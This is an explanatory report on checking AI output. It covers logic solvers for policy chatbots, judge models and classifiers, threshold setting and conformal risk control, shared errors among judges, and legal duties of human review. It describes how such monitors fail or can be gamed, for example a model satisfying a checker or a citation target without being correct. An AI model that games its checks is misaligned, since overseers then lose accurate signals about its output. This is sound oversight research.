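The airline's better argument was that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. New York warned users to double-check its chatbot's information, which might make it harder for them to show that they reasonably relied on it. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether such a warning has that effect, and it doesn't bind New York courts.

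Compensation would also have worked less well for MyCity. Air Canada could put things right by honouring its policy as the chatbot had described it. But New York can't make it lawful for a landlord to turn away a tenant with a voucher just because a chatbot said it was. The harm also falls on the tenant, who may never have seen the chatbot. It would be better to stop the answer before the landlord reads it.

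### From a sentence to a formula

*Formalisation* means translating a rule written in ordinary language into logic or code that a machine can test. The voucher rule, slightly simplified, shows how this works.

The first step is to name the facts that matter. Each of these variables is either true or false:

- **small**: the building is small enough for the exception
- **family**: the landlord or the landlord's family lives there
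- **refuse**: the landlord may refuse an applicant for paying with a voucher

The second step is to write the rule with these variables:

```
refuse ⇔ (small ∧ family)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The double arrow means that the left side is true whenever the right side is, and false otherwise. Three true-or-false variables have eight combinations, and the rule permits four of them:

| small | family | refuse |
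|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

Next, a language model translates the chatbot's answer into the same variables. Suppose a landlord who owns a 40-flat building but lives elsewhere asks about vouchers, and the chatbot answers that she may refuse them. The facts become small = false and family = false, and the conclusion becomes refuse = true.

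Finally, a *solver*, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, looks at the combinations that fit the facts. The answer is valid if its conclusion is true in all of them, invalid if it is false in all of them, and undetermined if it is true in only some. Here only the last row fits, and refuse is false in that row, so the answer is invalid. If the owner and her family lived in a small building, only the first row would fit, and the same answer would be valid.

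MyCity actually answered that landlords in general don't have to accept vouchers. The answer gave no facts about the building, so all four rows fit and the result is undetermined. A safe system must therefore hold back undetermined answers as well as invalid ones. It can also use the rows to improve the answer, because they show that the chatbot should ask about the size of the building and who lives there.

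A solver is more useful when rules interact. An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in low season. With the 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax, admission costs $35.75, so a chatbot answers that she can't afford it. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted this answer. But the park also sells $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit cuts her discount to 25% but lowers her total to $35.34. The solver found this option and returned "undetermined".

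### Amazon's checker

These researchers work on Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model turns a company's policy document into variables and rules, which staff can then correct. Three models separately translate each answer the chatbot produces. By default, the checker approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the solver finds it valid.

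In a later version of the paper, An and colleagues tested the checker on 377 correct and 186 faulty answers about 59 documents. They ran each answer through the checker three times, for 1,689 decisions in all, and nobody corrected the rules beforehand.

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Faulty answers | 10 | 548 |

The reported 99.4% "soundness" means that only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. The miss rate was only 1.8%, which is very good, but the false alarm rate was 85%. Of the 179 answers the checker approved, 10 were faulty, or about one in 18.

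An and colleagues defend the trade-off, arguing that in a regulated industry a wrong approval does real harm, while a chatbot can revise an answer that the checker rejects or pass the question to staff. Their argument is reasonable for a bank that quotes interest rates. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That description is harder to accept, because the checker detected 15% of the correct responses in this test. A panel of three judge models, the main alternative to a solver, approved about twice as many correct answers but three times as many faulty ones.

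In a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, the checker raised fewer false alarms after people spent several hours correcting the rules. It approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only about a third of the test answers were new to the people who made the corrections, so the improvement may be smaller in practice.

The solver's explanations also help a model revise its rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, the share approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. The model could in theory learn to satisfy the checker without being right, but on 14 questions that the documents could not answer, the checker approved only one revised answer, while the other methods approved between 9 and 14.

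According to AWS's documentation, the service's checks only return findings, so the customer has to write the software that blocks an answer. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### Agents, baggage fees and word counts

A chatbot's answer can be held until it is checked, but an agent may act many times before it finishes a task. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's steps as it works. A language model reads the policy and writes a small program for each rule. For example, one shop's policy requires refunds to go back to the original payment method, so a program compares the refund method with the original one before the agent can send the money. Each program returns true, false or unknown.

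In simulated telecom support, these checks raised a mid-sized model's success rate from 32% to 88%, but programs based on the written policy alone raised it to 42%. The rest of the gain came from rules that the researchers added after studying the agent's runs, and from checks based on each customer's request. In one case the policy allowed a top-up of "at most 2GB" of data but the task required exactly 2GB, so a program that followed the policy exactly would still have allowed the wrong amount.

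Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, go further and let the solver make the decision. The language model only extracts facts from the question, such as the weight of each bag, and never receives the full policy. On airline baggage fees, three of the four models they tested got 94% to 100% of the cases exactly right, compared with at most 38% when the models read the policy and answered directly. These were not the strongest models of 2026, which might do better unaided.

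On income tax, all four models scored 31% with the solver. They differ greatly in size, so the identical scores suggest that the problem was in the formalised tax rules they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their translations had gaps in some areas. Even so, no model got more than 10% of the tax cases right without the solver.

For workplace rules such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, the solver made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 93% to 97% with it and 95% to 96% without it. The hard part was deciding whether a situation broke the rule, and the language model did that with or without the solver.

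*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a text follows its instructions. Code checks requirements such as a word count, and a language model judges matters such as tone. With GPT-4.1, the system missed 23 of 429 faulty texts and wrongly rejected 18 of 391 good ones. When the same model judged each text as a whole, it missed 347 of the faulty texts, often because it estimated the word count instead of counting.

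The division of labour needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini put at least one requirement in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 cases, and sometimes wrote code that checked a text's topic by searching for a single keyword. It did better as an ordinary judge.

### What the guarantee covers

The solver's result is guaranteed to be correct if the rules and the answer were both translated correctly, but a small error in either translation can make an unlawful answer pass.

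Suppose the model that formalises the voucher rule misreads the exception. It exempts every small building and every building where the landlord's family lives:

```
refuse ⇔ (small ∨ family)
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". A landlord who lives in her own 40-flat building asks whether she may refuse vouchers, and the chatbot answers yes. This answer is translated correctly as small = false, family = true, refuse = true. The solver finds it valid under the mistaken rule, although it is invalid under the correct one. The landlord turns away a tenant unlawfully, and the city's log contains a proof that the advice followed the rule. Having three models translate the answer would not help, because the solver would test all three translations against the same wrong rule.

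A lawyer could miss a wrong symbol in a list of a thousand formulas, but she would probably notice the mistake in a concrete case. Amazon's tool can generate such cases from the rules for people to check. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) makes this more systematic. A model proposes several formulas for the same sentence, and the software works out where they differ. The two versions of the voucher rule differ in only two situations, a large building where the family lives and a small one where it doesn't. A second model then judges the situations that a looser formula would add, which is easier than judging a whole formula.

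If doubt remains, the method keeps the stricter formula, which risks blocking lawful answers rather than letting unlawful ones through. For 20 security rules that experts assessed, the method always chose a formula that was strict enough, while a majority vote among the proposed formulas chose one that was too loose for five. Acar and Goldweber found that the method still chose a formula that was too loose for at least three of 152 further rules.

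Translating the answer can also fail. All 23 faulty texts that Su and colleagues' system missed got through because GPT-4.1 changed them while passing them to the checking code, and the changed versions met the requirements. An ordinary program that copied the original text would presumably have prevented this.

Some systems use formal rules without a solver. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) puts accounting rules written in logic into a model's instructions. The share of correct answers to financial questions rose by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. The rules are useful guidance, but nothing checks the answer afterwards.

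An answer that has been proved correct can still leave the reader with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people routinely infer more from a statement than it logically implies. If a restaurant owner asks about going cashless and the chatbot answers "You may take card payments", the answer is true and any solver would approve it, but the owner will probably conclude that she can refuse cash. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such misunderstandings, since the models tend to draw the same conclusions as people.

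### Rules that resist translation

In *Moffatt*, Rivers had to decide whether the airline took reasonable care and whether the customer reasonably relied on the chatbot. A programmer can create a variable called reasonable_care, but somebody still has to decide whether it is true, and the solver simply uses that person's judgement. AWS itself warns that automated reasoning isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement.

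The vagueness is also useful. Rivers applied a test from a 1993 ruling of Canada's Supreme Court, made long before companies had chatbots like this one. A precise list of what a careful company had to do in 1993 would probably not have covered the case.

A checker may also need rules from several jurisdictions. A New York restaurant must follow city law on cash and state law on tips, and an undertaker must follow federal rules on prices. A checker built only from the city's laws would miss the rules on tips and prices. Rules from different places can also conflict. Suppose one country requires a company to keep customer records for seven years and another requires it to delete them on request. A solver can show that no action satisfies both, but it can't determine which law prevails unless somebody has already settled that and written it down.

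In standard logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory statements, so a contradiction can be dangerous if the software doesn't check for it. Amazon's checker tests for contradictions first. Ryanair's policy denies refunds to people who didn't take a flight that operated, but a later passage makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The model had formalised both passages as absolute rules. For a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, the checker reported that the facts were impossible and identified the two rules, so that a person could add the exception.

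Laws also change. In April 2024 MyCity gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, which had been right until the end of 2023, but it was now $16. A solver using the 2023 rule would have accepted $15 and rejected $16. To prevent this, each rule needs a start date and a person responsible for updating it.

Ethical norms are hardest to handle when people disagree about them. The charity that considered writing to widows in the week of the funeral could adopt a rule against contacting anyone within six months of a bereavement, and software could easily enforce it. But a formula would only record the charity's decision. It couldn't establish whether six months is long enough, or whether a charity should use someone's grief to raise money at all. Some people would object to any such appeal, while others would leave the choice to the widow.

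Air Canada's policy raises the similar question of whether an airline should refuse a discount to someone who books a flight on the day a grandparent dies. A perfect checker would not have addressed that question, although it would have stopped the chatbot's answer, and Moffatt, who would not have flown at the full fare, would have avoided the dispute.

### When logic is worth the effort

*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues for using a solver or similar check when the rules are strict and can be written down, checking takes little computation, and violations have serious consequences. A model that is right 99.9% of the time still doesn't show which answers are wrong, whereas a solver tests each one. The paper's evidence comes mainly from Sudoku, where one neural network solved 98.3% of familiar puzzles but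 only 3.2% when the number of given digits changed.

Sudoku is an unusually favourable case for checking answers against written rules, because it has no vague terms and its rules never change. Baggage fees, refund deadlines and minimum wages come fairly close, as does the voucher rule once a lawyer has checked the formula. Whether a company took reasonable care is not suited to this kind of checking, because a checker that returned "valid" would make one person's opinion look like a proof.

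Logic can still help with part of a vague question. To win, Moffatt had to prove five things: a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. An official would make a finding on each, and software could check that the official had considered all five and that the decision followed from the findings.

A city also has to consider how many answers a checker would hold back. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and 900 are right. At the rates in An and colleagues' main test, the checker would approve about 134 correct answers and two wrong ones. The other 864 would have to be revised or passed to staff. Even if corrected rules and feedback halved that number, the city would need a sizeable staff to handle the rest.

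For common questions, a simpler option needs no solver. Staff write the answers, a lawyer approves them, and the model only selects which one to show. A restaurant could then no longer get the answer that the city has no rule on cash. The model may still sometimes select the wrong answer, so each one should state which businesses or landlords it applies to.

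## Models that screen other models' output, and where to set the threshold

Suppose a rule says that advertisements for bank accounts must state their fees conspicuously. The rule is too vague for a solver to check, but a language model can read it and the advertisement and immediately judge whether the advertisement complies. Software can therefore use a language model to screen output against almost any policy people can write down. However, the model doesn't prove its judgment is correct, and somebody has to decide how likely a fault must be before the software holds an output back.

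### From a policy to a verdict

A *judge model* is a language model that receives another model's output and a policy, often with the user's original request, and writes a verdict such as "violation", usually with an explanation. A *screening classifier* receives the same material but returns only a probability for each permitted answer, such as 0.93 for "complies" and 0.07 for "violates". A program can compare these probabilities with a threshold.

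Judge models are much more expensive to run than classifiers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifiers with three of the cheaper commercial judges. The judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long, yet each classifier was significantly less accurate than the judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from the US bank Capital One that takes a text and a list of policies and returns "violation" or "compliance" for each policy. An organisation can rewrite its policies without retraining the model. AdaGuard can give only its verdicts, write out its reasoning for every policy, or do so only for the policies it rates as difficult. Its accuracy was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed violations and false alarms. On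 policies that were not in its training data, AdaGuard scored 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 in each of the other two modes. Across all the tests, it took an average of 2.6 seconds per text without reasoning, 7.5 with selective reasoning and 11.6 with full reasoning.

These scores only measure whether AdaGuard detected that a text broke at least one policy. When each policy was judged separately, selective reasoning scored 90.0 on easy policies and 63.5 on hard ones. When AdaGuard chose to reason, the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and overturned a right one in about 17%. All the tests used messages from users, not generated output, and AI had written the unfamiliar policies, so the error rates in a real office may differ.

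*A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes another Capital One system, tested on AI-written marketing drafts. The bank had 460 requirements, too many to check one by one for every draft, so a search model picks the 50 that seem most relevant. On average, these include 89% of the requirements that apply. A checking model then compares the draft with each of the 50, writes out its reasoning and answers true or false.

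In a test where half the drafts broke the requirement being checked, the best checking model gave the right answer 66.5% of the time and caught 74% of the violations. These figures imply that it also flagged about 41% of the drafts that complied. On average, about ten requirements applied to each draft. If false alarms were independent, a draft that met all ten would have a 0.5% chance of getting through without a flag.

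This checking model was very small, and a larger one would probably do much better. But a better model wouldn't fix the test's other flaw, which was that the software counted a draft as compliant if it couldn't read the model's response. About 5% of responses were not in the required format. A screen in real use should hold a draft when it can't read the response.

### Sixty answers and four sets of verdicts

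Models produced the labels in the marketing test, but people don't always agree on what counts as a bad output either. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, studied a marketing assistant that a company was still developing. Before each release, the assistant answered a set of test questions, up to 133 by the end, and a program decided whether the new version could go ahead. To pass, a version had to meet five targets:

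- handle at least 80% of the questions successfully
- keep track of the conversation in at least 90% of the relevant tests
- pass at least 95% of the safety tests
- cite a source in at least 80% of the answers that needed one
- answer 95% of the questions within 15 seconds

The program rejected a version if any result was far from its target, and referred narrower failures to engineers. It passed 36 of 38 runs and rejected the other two because, in each, only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Maiorano acknowledges that a model could game the citation target. The program checked whether an answer cited a source, but not whether the source supported the answer.

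Maiorano then took 40 individual answers that this release gate had passed and 20 that it had failed. Two people, here called A and B, assessed all 60 without seeing the gate's verdicts. So did a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to reject any answer that missed the point of the question, invented something or was unsafe. The published agreement rates imply these counts:

| | Answers rejected | Also rejected by A | Also rejected by B |
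|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Judge model | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Person A | 12 | – | 4 |
| Person B | 6 | 4 | – |

The judge accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the gate failed. The gate failed 16 of the 20 for being slow and the other four because of internal errors, and neither problem is visible in the text. The judge also rejected nine answers that the gate passed, for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off. Maiorano concludes that the two checks complement each other. This is convincing for slow answers, but the judge may have been wrong about some of the nine it rejected, since A rejected only six of the 40 answers that the gate passed and B only four.

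The judge's miss rate depends on whose verdicts count as correct. The judge missed 4 of the 12 answers that A rejected (33%) and 3 of the 6 that B rejected (50%).

### Agreement beyond chance

A and B gave the same verdict on 50 of the 60 answers, or 83.3%. But A accepted 80% of the answers and B accepted 90%, so they would often have agreed even if their rejections had been random. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, for a total agreement of 74%.

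*Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.833 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.359

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Person B and the release gate agreed on 63.3% of the answers, but their kappa was 0. The kappa for Persons A and B was low because they rarely rejected the same answer. Of the 14 answers that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only four.

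Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all outputs are good, because chance agreement is then close to 100% and a few disagreements can bring kappa down to about zero. Kazemi Rad and colleagues therefore compared a person's assessments with a model's using Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For A and B, AC1 would be about 0.78, which looks far better than the kappa of 0.359. The raw counts are probably more useful than either statistic for choosing a screen, since four shared rejections out of 14 show directly how little A and B agreed about bad answers. If a company's own assessors disagree this much, it should clarify its policy before blaming the judge model.

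### Why most flagged outputs may be good

Bad outputs are usually much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, so most flags may be false alarms, as in the example of the court checking citations. Suppose a screen with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate checks 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are bad.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
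| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged outputs, or 27%, are bad. The screen is still useful because it reduces the share of released outputs that are bad from 2% to about 0.2%.

If half of the outputs were bad, 95% of the same screen's flags would be correct. A test with equal numbers of good and bad outputs can therefore make a screen look much more precise than it will be in use. In Purpura and colleagues' balanced test, 64% of the checking model's flags were correct. If its error rates stayed the same but only 2% of outputs were bad, it would flag about 4,170 of every 10,000 outputs, and fewer than 4% of those flags would be correct.

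### What each mistake costs

If a screen returns a score, its owner can choose how many outputs it holds. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also stops more good ones, so the best setting depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an output is bad, *L* the loss if a bad output is released and *H* the cost if a good one is held. Releasing the output has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Holding is cheaper when

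(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces rules of this kind to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. With *H* set to 1, the rule is the one Kalai and colleagues used to decide whether a model should answer or say "I don't know".

An online bookshop whose model recommends novels is a low-stakes example. A poor recommendation costs the shop $2 in goodwill, and withholding a good one costs $1 in lost sales. The threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, so the shop should show a recommendation even if there is a 30% chance that it is poor.

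The invented benefits case has much higher stakes. Suppose a wrongful refusal does $5,000 of harm, while delaying a correct refusal for a payroll check costs $10. The threshold is then 10/5,010, or about 0.2%. The scoring model gave the woman a 35% chance of qualifying. Even taken at face value, that is about 175 times the threshold, so her refusal should have been checked before it went out. By this formula, the office's 50% cutoff would make sense only if a wrongful refusal did no more harm than briefly delaying a correct one.

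*L* has to include harm to people outside the organisation, such as the tenants in the New York chatbot case. A city that counted only its own costs would set the threshold too high.

The formula also assumes that holding a bad output costs nothing. If staff spend *H* on every held output, good or bad, the threshold becomes *H*/*L*. The threshold for the benefit refusal barely changes, but the bookshop's rises from 33% to 50%. Both versions assume that the staff then make the right decision.

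### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold only works if the score is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 10% of the outputs with a score of 10% are bad. Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as answering factual questions and picking out names in a text. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident where they made the most errors. They were fairly old and were rating their own answers, but *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites research that found judge models overconfident too.

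A strict threshold makes miscalibration costly. If the benefits office's software estimates a 0.1% risk of a wrongful refusal when the true risk is 2%, the office will send the letter and accept an expected loss of $100 to avoid a delay that costs about $10.

An office can correct the scores with labelled examples, as long as bad outputs tend to score higher than good ones. Staff take past outputs with similar scores, find what share were bad, and use that share as the probability that a new output with a similar score is bad. Kotte found that, on most datasets, scores based on a model's confidence in each piece of text were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It usually worked better to ask the model the same question ten times and measure how often its answers agreed.

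Very low thresholds require a lot of labels. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.2% of the outputs in some range of scores are bad, staff would have to label about 1,500 of them and find none that are bad.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

*Conformal risk control* uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error rate below a chosen limit. The scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. The method works even if they are poor, but the screen then has to hold back more outputs.

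Suppose an office wants no more than 0.5% of its outputs to be both bad and released. It labels 1,000 past outputs, runs them through the screen and counts how many bad ones would have been released at each possible threshold. With *n* examples and a target rate of α, it may use a threshold if

bad examples released ≤ (*n* + 1) × α − 1

Here the right-hand side is 1,001 × 0.005 − 1 = 4.005, so the screen may release four bad examples. If the 1,000 include 20 bad ones, the office lowers the threshold until the screen holds 16 of them. A plain 0.5% of 1,000 would have allowed five, but the formula is stricter because it counts the next, unseen output as if it were a bad one that got through.

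The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the guarantee and explains that it holds on average over both the labelled examples and the new case. An office that happens to draw an unrepresentative 1,000 examples can therefore exceed its limit.

The limit can also hide a high error rate in a small group, as *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows. If 5% of an office's letters are in a minority language and all the errors fall on them, one in ten of those letters could be bad and released without breaking the overall limit of 0.5%. A separate threshold for each group prevents this but requires labelled examples from every group.

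Another weakness is that the 0.5% is a share of all outputs, including those the screen holds. A screen that holds 9,900 of 10,000 outputs meets the target even if half of the other 100 are bad. Amazon's "soundness" figure has the same weakness.

Kotte instead limits the share of errors among released outputs. If the model's error rate is above the target, the screen then has to hold at least

(error rate − target) / (1 − target)

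of the outputs. For example, a model that is wrong 24% of the time can't meet a 10% target unless the screen holds at least 15.6% of its answers, however good the score is.

### When new cases are different

The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new cases to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and could have arrived in any order. This stops being true if a vendor updates the model, the law changes or a different group of people starts to apply.

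*Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that the expected error rate can rise as high as the target plus the *total variation distance* between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference in how likely any event is under each. If that distance is 0.1, a limit of 0.5% could in the worst case become an error rate of 10.5%.

In Kotte's tests, fixed thresholds missed their target in 15 of 25 settings where the cases changed gradually. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, they missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. These transfers were hard, since the models got at least 40% of the new cases wrong.

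Adjusting the threshold as results came in reduced the failures under gradual change from 15 to one, but it still failed in 14 of the 16 transfers. Another method, which released an output only when the evidence so far showed it was safe, always met the target, but it needed the right answer for every case, including those it had held. Kotte proved that a method that learns only about errors in released outputs can't guarantee the target under every possible change unless it releases nothing. A benefits office that relies on appeals to find errors would be in roughly that position, and it wouldn't even hear about every wrongful refusal.

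*Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that labelling examples from the new conditions and setting the threshold again restores the guarantee. An office should therefore do both after every change of model or policy.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge model is of little use if it believes the same false statements as the model it checks. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied a simple version of this problem, in which two models assess the same claims separately. Suppose that one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If the better model's errors are all shared, both will accept 5%, or ten times as many. In general, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two error rates and ρ as the correlation between the errors, the share that both accept is

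*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. If two models' errors were correlated to that degree, about 2.1% of false claims would get past both models at the error rates above, over four times the rate if their errors were independent.

Using models from different families helped less than one might expect. In one analysis, based on the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another analysis, that share rose slightly. The judge's accuracy usually matters more than whether it comes from a different company.

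Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. By Kohli's estimate, the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, but many items were ambiguous, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

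Screening classifiers and judge models can make the same mistakes even though they work differently. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judges repeated 96% of one classifier's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. A company could save money by letting a classifier decide the clear cases and sending the rest to a judge, but even with ideal thresholds, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

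Some evidence favours mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Some records of Claude's reviews also can't be verified.

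Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without labels. An office can ask both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look correct. Finding that kind of error requires checking an outside record, such as payroll in the benefits case.

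## Human review: what the law asks and what trials find

The law often requires a person to take part in important decisions, which gives them a chance to check a model's output against the original record. But an employee who approves hundreds of outputs a day may formally meet that requirement and catch very few errors. In recent trials, doctors and trainee teachers rejected a substantial share of the wrong AI advice they received, but they also accepted some of it even though their own judgement was correct.

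### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. A law that allows automation must contain suitable safeguards.

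European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that a decision can still be based "solely" on automated processing if an employee just signs whatever the computer produces. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, the caseworker in the invented benefits case, who signed two hundred notices in a batch, probably didn't make the decisions. Even at two minutes each, reading the files would have taken nearly seven hours.

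Sometimes one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The EU court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman who was refused a loan could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated it.

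If a benefits office bought its scores from a contractor and nearly always followed them, the contractor could therefore fall under Article 22 too. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers a generated summary, which contains no score but can influence a decision just as strongly.

### Oversight duties that do not apply yet

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, migration and public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system, according to the text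 reproduced by activeMind.legal.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act makes suppliers too responsible for this bias, which also depends on the system's design and on where people use it. For example, a software company can display a warning about over-reliance, but the benefits office using the software decides how many files each employee has to clear a week.

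No organisation has to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

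The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### California's rules for businesses

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use software to replace human judgement in important decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't cover government agencies, so they would not apply to a benefits office.

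A business is exempt from these rules if, for each decision, a person who knows how to interpret the output examines it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the software before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, it need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

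California thus lets businesses choose between human review of every case and, in effect, human review for those who ask. The AI Act will require oversight of every high-risk system, whether or not anyone complains. In both places, people are protected only if the reviewers notice errors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what seemed to be a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

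These figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and 30% of the later ones were wrong. The comparison is also between correct and wrong suggestions, not between working with AI and working alone, so some of the gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI system. An expert's estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test.

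In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of that line, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. So although the AI brought their estimates closer to the truth on average, it did slightly more harm than good where the estimate affects the patient's treatment.

The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments. In many assessments the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the share is higher among those where it was wrong. However, some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

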